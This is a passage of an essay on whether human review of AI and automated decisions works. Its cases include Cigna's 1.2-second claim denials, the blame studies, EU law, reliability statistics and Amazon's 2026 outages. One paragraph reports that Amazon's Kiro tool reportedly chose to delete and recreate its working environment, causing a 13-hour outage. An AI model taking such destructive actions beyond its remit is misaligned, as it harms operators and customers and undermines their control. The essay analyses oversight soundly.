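The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible when a system they barely control fails. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that the person nearest the machine can take the blame in a way that protects the machine and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes although the control room had given them misleading information.

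Ordinary accountability also means that somebody answers for a failure, but the blame matches what that person could have known and done. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee without reading the chart is accountable in this sense. A clerk who must approve 400 automated decisions an hour without being able to see the files behind them is in a crumple zone if her employer blames her for a bad one.

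In many real cases, the human overseer deserves some but not all of the blame. In March 2018 a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The sole operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged her, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved some of the blame because she could have watched the road. But she had no part in the decisions about the brakes and the staffing, and nobody faced criminal charges for those.

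In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) apply Elish's idea to AI agents. They argue that a person can oversee an agent only if she understands what it can do, sees what it is doing, has control over it and can step in before the damage is done. They quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions. A permission prompt lets the user decide, but it doesn't help her understand what she is permitting. Passi and Singh think users in this position risk becoming "liability sponges".

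### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The best-documented case of review apparently done for show comes from Cigna, an American health insurer whose plans cover 18 million people. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported the case in March 2023. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used software to pick out claims that did not match PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), its list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

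Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

The documents also suggest why Cigna signed in batches. An ordinary denial passes through a nurse and a doctor and can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying the claim had been cheaper for inexpensive tests. In 2014 Cigna's officials considered adding a nerve test to the list. They estimated that the change would reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Ordinary review would probably have cost more. Signing in batches therefore made these denials worth issuing, but some executives doubted that it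 was lawful. According to one of them, the company's lawyers "sent it back saying it was OK".

Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

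Cigna told ProPublica that the report was "biased and incomplete". The company said it had built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that nobody lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It declined to give further details. Cigna also said in a statement that only a small subset of services go through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. In its court filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

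If the reporting is accurate, the case supports the first two premises well. Because the law required a doctor to make the decision, the company had doctors sign, and a doctor who never opened the file could not notice a mistake. The case supports the third premise much less. Reporters named several of the doctors, but the patients sued the company, so the signatures helped the company without making the doctors take the blame in its place.

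The PxDx case is weak evidence about careful review of a system known to be accurate, because PxDx was a matching rule and no published figure shows how often its denials were wrong. The case does show how sign-off can become a formality when an insurer gains from every denial.

### What judges and legislators did next

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that doctors used its PxDx tool, so a medical director had made each decision, as the plans promised. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that the plans could not reasonably be read to let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He therefore allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and one under California's unfair competition law. He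 dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the patients could not sue over PxDx because they had not rebutted Cigna's evidence that it had not used the tool on their claims.

The court assumed for its ruling that the patients' allegations were true, without deciding whether they were. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

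Some states now require human involvement by law. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from replacing a clinician's decision on medical necessity, according to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that four states passed bills in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to deny such claims, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists more.

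The kind of sign-off that caused the scandal might satisfy some of these laws. Georgia forbids insurers to issue AI denials without a licensed provider's "review and approval", according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Nebraska and Iowa do not allow AI to be the sole basis for a denial. A company could argue that a doctor who clicks through fifty denials in ten seconds has approved them, and that her click is a second basis. Arizona's law is harder to evade. According to the American Medical Association, a medical director there must review each denial individually, using independent medical judgement. Indiana goes further on one kind of decision. Mondaq reports that an insurer there may not rely on software alone to reduce a claim to a cheaper billing code on grounds of medical necessity unless a person has first read the patient's medical record.

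In the terms of the worked example, the laws in Arizona and Indiana are meant to make S depend on examination. Whether they succeed will depend on enforcement, since a company can record an independent judgement that nobody made. But the time spent on reviews is easy to measure. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and a regulator who saw 121,000 denials under one doctor's name would need little more evidence that the doctor had not examined each case.

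These laws mostly let insurers use software to approve claims without a doctor seeing them. In effect, legislators have chosen selective review, based on who suffers if the software is wrong. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, and the insurer can decide whether to check, but a wrong denial harms the patient, who has no say in whether anyone checks.

A duty to exercise judgement can still fail if the employer punishes reviewers for doing so. A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how many days of rehabilitation an elderly patient needs. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimate, and staff who missed it risked discipline. A reviewer held to such a target may have plenty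 of time and the patient's file, and still be unable to change the outcome.

### Why a reviewer may hide behind the machine

In the crumple-zone account, blame moves from the system to the person. It can also move from the person to the system, and Albright provides some of the best evidence that it does. She studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges there already had a rating of each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but it didn't change how the ratings were calculated.

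That allowed Albright to distinguish between two explanations. If algorithms influence judges only by informing them, a recommendation based on a rating the judges already had should change nothing. If a recommendation of leniency also reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, lenient decisions should become more common. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend among high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation.

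Part of the rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she estimated the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. She also found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though a rating gave judges no new information about them.

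Her explanation is that a judge who releases someone without a recommendation bears all the blame if that person commits a crime, whereas a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame with whoever designed it. Her results are consistent with this but do not prove it, since she did not measure blame. Judges may instead have taken the policy as a sign of what the state wanted, or found it easier to follow a default.

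Research on mock jurors suggests that fear of blame would be realistic, at least for doctors. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly if he had followed the advice than if he had rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, they showed no similar leniency to a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard treatment.

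Michael Bernstein and colleagues published a related experiment in 2025 in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| Share who found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it and the radiologist dismissed the flag | 73% | 79% |

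Agreeing with the software gave the radiologist little protection from blame, and the small drops in the second row could be due to chance. Wrongly disagreeing with it was clearly worse. Participants blamed the radiologist less when they learned how often the software raised false alarms, at least in the brain-bleed case.

Given these numbers, blame can distort the decisions of even an attentive, skilled reviewer. With the losses in the worked example, overriding does more good than harm when the output is more than about 29% likely to be wrong. Suppose the reviewer instead tries to minimize her own blame, and people blame her 1.5 times as much for a mistake made against the system's advice as for an equally harmful one made in line with it, which is roughly the ratio of 73% to 50%. She would then override only when she was at least about 37% sure the output was wrong. If the ratio were five,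 she would wait until she was 67% sure, and she would let through many errors that she had good reason to suspect.

Some reluctance to override the system would be useful, since most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues would have done better by overriding less. But it would also silence a reviewer who has noticed something important that the system missed, and an organisation that employs her to catch such cases would get much less than it paid for. Review may also let the organisation and the reviewer each avoid blame, as when a company says that a doctor approved a decision and the doctor says that she followed the system.

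### What European law asks for

European law has tried for some time to deal with approvals given without real review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

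Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having a person sign off on them. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that a token sign-off is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A loan officer who nearly always follows the score therefore does not make the decision a human one.

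Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges the makers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article obliges organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither article requires anyone to examine every output. The Act comes closest to requiring full review for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

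These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

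In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, for reasons documented in research on automation bias and overrides. He also thought the policies do harm, because the promise of a human overseer makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and allows agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

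In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that legislators add humans to algorithmic systems carelessly, though they take no side on whether a human should be involved. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A legislator notices something that algorithms do badly, adds a person who does it well, and assumes that the pair will have the strengths of both. But the combined system has its own problems, such as the reviewer's tendency to defer to the algorithm.

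Crootof and colleagues also list the roles a human in the loop might have: correcting errors, keeping things running in a breakdown, giving reasons, treating the person concerned with dignity, slowing the process down, carrying responsibility, or only preserving a human job. These roles call for different arrangements. Catching errors takes evidence and time, for example, while listening to an applicant requires meeting them. Crootof and colleagues want legislators to specify the role and then regulate the whole arrangement of people and machine, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors. The paper cites the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to do this.

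Neither criticism justifies letting algorithms run without human oversight. Green wants agencies to scrutinize algorithms more closely before deploying them, and some algorithms would fail that scrutiny.

### What the evidence of theatre supports

Where the three premises hold, they show that a particular signature is worthless to the public, but not that careful examination would be. If, as former employees said, the doctors at Cigna did not review at all, their case is not evidence about the value of full review.

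An organisation can end a sham review by examining the outputs or by no longer claiming to. Cigna could have had its doctors open the files. Or it could have written to patients that its software had rejected the claim because the test was not on the list for their diagnosis, that no doctor had looked at it, and that one would if they asked. State laws now rule out such a letter in many places, but it would have been honest and might have led more patients to appeal.

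Openly removing the review ends the deception but may not end the harm. Suppose one in ten of the 300,000 denials was wrong (an invented figure) and 5% of the wrongly refused patients appealed and won. Appeals would then correct 1,500 of the 30,000 mistakes. A better denial letter might raise that to 10,000, which would still leave two-thirds uncorrected. Removing the review is a good solution only if the system is accurate, and a company that has never examined the outputs doesn't know whether it is.

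Critics have a stronger argument than that sham reviews should be removed. They can say that full review becomes a sham. If people stop looking when errors are rare, and employers gain nothing by making them look, then a rule that demands careful review of a very accurate system will eventually produce signatures without real review, even if everyone starts out sincere. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a milder version of this drift in public offices, where time pressure and productivity targets make it reasonable for officials to defer to the AI. Spatola calls the result "procedural theater".

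The prediction is plausible, but it doesn't always hold. Radiologists in the German screening study still read the mammograms that software had tagged as normal, which may be a poor use of their time but is real review. In the worked example, the prediction depends on the organisation getting as much protection from a signature without a real check as from one with it. A court or regulator that asked how long reviewers spent, and how many deliberately planted errors they caught, would remove much of that protection. Those questions would also raise the cost of review, and for a very accurate system it might then be more sensible to drop full review openly.

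Defenders have two further replies, which don't depend on how often the reviewer catches errors. One is that a named person who will have to answer for a system has a reason to demand a better one. The US Congress relied on this idea in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, when it made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts and vouch for the controls that produce them. Nobody expects them to check every entry, but they can insist on better controls because they run the company.

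A reviewer at the end of the process usually can't insist on anything. If she bears the blame but cannot change or stop the system, fear of blame will only make her slower or more inclined to follow its advice. The reply is therefore a good argument for a named owner with the power to switch the system off, but a weak one for having someone approve each output. Brandwine has a similar owner in mind when he wants whoever deployed an agent to answer for its outages.

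The other reply is that some decisions are owed a human hearing, whatever its effect on accuracy. Someone facing jail or the loss of state benefits may reasonably want to explain herself to a person who can understand what that loss means. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson add that in a democracy those who judge should be liable to judgement themselves, and no machine is. This argument doesn't apply to invoices or code, and it doesn't require a person to examine every case, since hearings can be held only for those who want them. Article 22 provides roughly this kind of right.

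Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, doubts that there is a general right to a human decision. In a 2020 article he argued that people would often be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one whose errors the state has measured and kept within bounds. His view is most persuasive where the human is less accurate and less consistent than the machine, as most of the bail judges seem to have been, and less persuasive for someone who wants to be heard as well as scored correctly.

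There is experimental evidence that people value being heard, apart from any effect on the result. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards a target set by an experimenter. Students who could give their opinion before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but even those who gave it afterwards thought the procedure fairer than students with no say did. This supports giving people a hearing, but it is also a warning, because even a hearing that could not change the decision made the procedure seem fairer. An official who can reverse the system's decisions will sometimes reverse a correct one, and a legislature that grants a real hearing has to accept some of those mistakes.

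## Review as a margin against rare failures

Defenders of thorough review also argue that it works like an engineer's safety margin. An organisation judges a system by its record, which contains only the failures that have already happened. Some failures are too rare to have appeared yet, and they may do more harm than all the others together. A person who examines every output has a chance of catching such a failure, so defenders conclude that the organisation should keep paying for checks that nearly always find nothing.

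Thorough review protects against rare failures, much as fire insurance does. But unlike insurance, which pays out whenever the house burns down, review helps only if the reviewer notices the failure.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system has produced n outputs, and somebody has checked them all and found no errors. If every output has the same chance p of being wrong, and the errors are unrelated, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper limit, which solves

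(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 clean outputs, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. (Lonkar's figure of 2,995 comes from the same equation without rounding.) At that rate, full review in the worked example breaks even if an uncaught error costs about $10,000. Dropping review could still be a mistake for a firm with errors that expensive.

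The more an error costs, the longer the track record has to be. Each check in the example costs $4 and causes about $2 of damage through wrong overrides, so it must prevent about $6 of loss to break even. The table uses the same 60% catch rate.

| Loss from one uncaught error | Error rate at which full review breaks even | Clean outputs needed to bring the upper limit down to that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
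| $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A firm that produces 100,000 outputs a year would need three centuries to reach the last row.

The table favours review in two ways. First, it uses the upper limit, which is the highest failure rate that fits the record, and the true rate is probably lower. Someone who cares only about average losses should instead use the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, that average after n clean outputs is about 1/n, so she would need only a third as many clean outputs. Using 3/n is deliberately cautious, which makes sense for a firm that a single failure could bankrupt.

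Second, a wrong override in the table costs $400 however much an error costs. If a wrong override always does 40% as much harm as an uncaught error, review does more harm than good at any error rate below about 0.33%, and 900 outputs without an error are enough to bring the upper limit on the error rate down to that level. The case for a margin is therefore strongest where an override only causes delay, as when a clerk holds a payment for a day and phones the supplier. It is much weaker where rejecting the system's answer means acting on a different one that could be disastrous, as at Überlingen.

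### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Aircraft software raises the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to about 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

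Testers could instead try to extrapolate from how fast a program improves as programmers fix it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard. The last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

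Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in another 1993 paper. They showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody had any prior view of its failure rate, it has only about an even chance of running equally long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a firm with 3,000 clean outputs has roughly even odds of at least one error in the next 3,000. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by testing.

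Few organisations need an error rate of one in a billion for briefs or invoices, and many AI systems are easier to test than a flight computer. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a tiny chance of failure per input adds up over a flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system would need only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard if it received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. A model that drafts contracts is closer to that system than to flight software, since it can produce thousands of test drafts overnight.

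But testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which Butler and Finelli point out can take much longer than running the system. Checking a contract or a diagnosis requires a competent person with the source documents. At $4 each, checking the 300,000 outputs in the table's third row would cost $1.2 million. A small firm would never recover that sum, though a firm that produces millions of outputs a year soon would.

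Some errors can be counted without review because someone reports them, as when an unpaid supplier complains. Other errors can go undetected, so the record shows fewer errors than the system makes. Naito notes that an institution responds only to the errors it detects. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a year and its reviewers catch 60. If the reviewers become overloaded and catch only 30, the institution's recorded errors halve, while the number reaching customers rises from 40 to 70.

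### When past accuracy misleads

The rule of three assumes that future outputs will resemble past ones. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the program was raising too many false alarms. Staff could notice the false alarms because alarms interrupt people. If the pandemic had instead made the program miss cases, staff would have seen fewer alarms, which could also have meant that fewer patients had sepsis.

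A system's track record can go out of date even when nothing in the outside world changes. When a supplier replaces the model behind a product, the old version's clean outputs give the customer much weaker evidence of the new one's reliability.

The rule also assumes that errors are unrelated. Suppose the 3,000 clean outputs came from 100 kinds of document, and the system gets each kind either always right or always wrong. Then the firm has effectively run only 100 tests, and the upper limit is 3%.

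One model used everywhere also makes the same mistake everywhere. If errors were unrelated and occurred at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a firm with 100,000 outputs a year would see about 100 mistakes a year, which it could plan for. A fault that has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, and spoils 10,000 outputs before anyone notices, would also average 100 mistakes a year. But the firm would have about a 90% chance of not seeing the fault in ten years.

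Ordinary software has already failed like this. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Earlier updates of the same type had worked, and CrowdStrike later listed those successes among its reasons for releasing this one. An automatic check had also passed the faulty file because the check contained a bug.

A second model is a limited safeguard because models often make the same errors. In a 2025 study of hundreds of language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests. Programs that people write separately also tend to fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than chance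 would predict. Butler and Finelli relied on such experiments when they rejected the idea that combining the answers of separately written programs by vote could be proved reliable enough for aircraft.

A reviewer can stop a repeated fault after spotting one instance, as in the earlier example of the misread invoice layout, but only if she can recognise the error in a single output. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted the cost of care, and the health system had spent less on them. Doctors helped decide who received the extra care, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Any one patient's score could look reasonable, and the researchers found the error by comparing thousands of scores with health records.

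### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop failed several times in early March 2026, and people disagree about whether AI caused the failures. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which shut shoppers out of checkout, account pages and prices for six hours. Roytburg dates that outage to 5 March, while The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* reports a nearly six-hour outage on 2 March. According to The Indian Express, Amazon lost 120,000 orders in the 2 March failure and 6.3 million in the one on 5 March.

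Journalists reported that Amazon's internal documents described AI as a considerable factor in the company's failures. The Financial Times saw two versions of a paper for a meeting on 10 March. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. An internal review named Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as a primary contributor to the failure on 2 March. For the much larger failure on 5 March, it identified a change that went live without approval.

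Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting one user's error spread further than it should have. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocks the distinction between an AI that writes bad code and one that reads an old page and gives bad advice.

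The accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Fortune (2026), both drawing on the Financial Times, report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV describes something broader, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that requires two reviews before engineers deploy a change. Amazon's denial and NDTV's account could both be true, because the reset applies to every change to those systems, whether or not AI was used.

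Press reports also linked an earlier 13-hour interruption, in December 2025, to Kiro, another Amazon coding tool, which had reportedly chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame, but The Stack reported that the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The March outages are often cited as a warning against removing people. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* concludes from them that senior staff should review AI-assisted changes wherever revenue or customers are at stake. But according to Amazon, a person already stood between the AI's advice and the website, and that person followed the advice. A more senior engineer might have known that the wiki page was out of date. Still, sending every change to a senior engineer helps only if that engineer checks where the advice came from.

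The outage that lost 6.3 million orders supports a different remedy. If an engineer deployed that change without the approval it needed, Amazon already required a check but lacked a mechanism to enforce it. A deployment system that blocked unapproved changes would have enforced the rule, and one that released changes to a small share of shoppers first would have limited the damage. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical systems and longer-term "deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning automatic checks, some of them by AI agents. The case doesn't show how often Amazon's AI tools are wrong, so it is poor evidence about reviewing a system known to be reliable.

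### Whether the margin exists

How much protection a reviewer provides against rare failures depends on her chance of noticing them. Suppose a firm with 100,000 outputs a year faces a one-in-ten chance each year of a failure that costs $50 million. Full review costs $600,000 a year, including the cost of wrong overrides. A reviewer with a 30% chance of catching the failure saves an average of $1.5 million a year, well above the cost of review. Review stops being worthwhile if her chance falls below 12%. It could plausibly be that low, because catch rates fall when errors are rare and unforeseen failures are harder to recognise.

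Reviewers can miss errors that are common and obvious. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research, and the other had signed the brief without reading the cases. LexBlog argues that the real lesson is that "the human reviewer was the safeguard that failed". The airline's lawyers, rather than the reviewer, exposed the invented cases when they couldn't find them.

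Adding a reviewer can also weaken existing barriers. In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra safeguards can make a system less safe for three reasons. A new safeguard can itself cause an accident, as when an added guard turns out to be a thief. People relax when they know that others are also on watch. An organisation that feels safer may take greater risks, such as running faster or with thinner margins elsewhere.

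Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of errors. Two reviewers working independently at the same standard would catch 84%. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 35%, together they would catch about 58%, and the firm would have paid for two reviews to get a slightly worse result than one. The same can happen when an engineer tests his code less carefully because a senior colleague will look at it.

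Hospitals have long used this kind of review, and many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. In 2020 Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of the practice and found too little evidence to say whether it reduces errors. In a later study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses almost always did one. But the second nurse worked independently in only 1% of these cases. In more than 90%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. Among the doses that required a double check, errors were about as common with a full check as without one.

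A reviewer who sees an AI system's answer before forming her own is in the position of the second nurse in a medication double check. When Andrea Douglass and colleagues tested nurses in a simulation in 2018, double checks caught more errors than single checks. All the pairs who double-checked noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who used a single check. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 33% and 9%. Nurses can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but to find a wrong dose they have to redo the calculation.

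One result in Westbrook's study favours checking. When nurses did a double check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. The nurses may have checked when something seemed doubtful, or more careful nurses may have been more likely to ask for a second opinion. If the first explanation is right, checking because of doubt is more useful than checking because of a rule.

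### Barriers that cost less

A reviewer who catches rare failures may still not be worth the cost if a cheaper measure would prevent them. For example, the firm that faces a $50 million failure could limit the size of any single payment. If the limit prevents nine failures in ten, the average loss falls from $5 million a year to $500,000. A reviewer who catches 30% of the remaining failures then saves only $150,000 a year but still costs $600,000. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $500,000. An organisation should therefore work out the value of review after it has put the cheap barriers in place.

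Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 when both kinds of barrier, human review and automatic limits, were missing. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that no second technician had reviewed the installation. If such a review had cost $100, the loss would have paid for 4.6 million of them. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that took the trades, but no automatic control enforced it. An enforced limit would have stopped the losses even if a reviewer of the installation could not have seen their cause.

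Making actions reversible reduces the loss from an error even if no one notices the error in advance. A shop that can restore yesterday's version of its website in five minutes loses far fewer orders to a bad change than one that can't. After its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages, so that it could stop a bad one after only a few machines had crashed.

Defenders of review can answer that each of these barriers stops only the kinds of harm somebody anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues make this point about agents, which may edit files or move data without exceeding any spending limit. Some harm, such as publishing a medical record or giving a fatal dose, can't be undone. Automatic barriers can also fail, as the bug in CrowdStrike's check showed. But Mitchell and colleagues concede that checking outputs alone won't reliably catch an agent's errors, so their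 argument supports having people watch an agent at work, with the power to stop it, more than having people approve what it delivers.

### Catches that repaid years of checking

The best evidence that defenders of thorough review have is a handful of cases in which one person prevented a disaster. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. She found the safety evidence insufficient and kept asking for more, despite pressure from the manufacturer. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, because she had never approved it. The harm she prevented was large enough to justify careful reviews of a great many harmless drugs.

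In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had actually detected sunlight on clouds. His override passes Meehl's broken-leg test because he had strong evidence that the system had not used.

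Like Überlingen, these cases are famous for how they ended, so they don't show how many checks it takes to produce one such catch, or what harm the same caution does elsewhere. After thalidomide, Congress tightened the rules for new drugs. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the stricter rules had cut the number of new medicines by more than half and cost patients more than they saved. Other economists disputed his figures, but delaying good drugs does real harm, comparable to the harm done when reviewers wrongly override correct AI output.

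Kelsey and Petrov also had advantages that few reviewers of AI output have, and neither had to review hundreds of items a day. Kelsey spent more than a year on one application and could demand evidence from the company. Petrov dealt with a single alarm that was obviously important.

An organisation could imitate those conditions for the outputs that can do the most damage. If a firm knew that all its catastrophic risk lay in 1,000 of its 100,000 outputs, it could spend $100 on checking each of those, 25 times the $4 in the example. That would cost $100,000 a year, compared with $400,000 for checking everything. This works for payments, because the firm can see the amount in advance. It works less well for cases like the advice Amazon's engineer took from an old wiki page, because nothing about the advice showed how much damage it could do.

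## Review as practice that keeps people competent

Kelsey had trained as a pharmacologist and a physician before she read the thalidomide file, and Petrov was an engineer who knew the warning system he was watching. Someone who had only ever approved a system's output would probably have missed both problems. Defenders of thorough review therefore value it partly because it keeps reviewers competent. Their argument has three premises.

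1. People will sometimes have to take over from an AI system, or judge whether it still works.
2. Skill fades when people stop using it.
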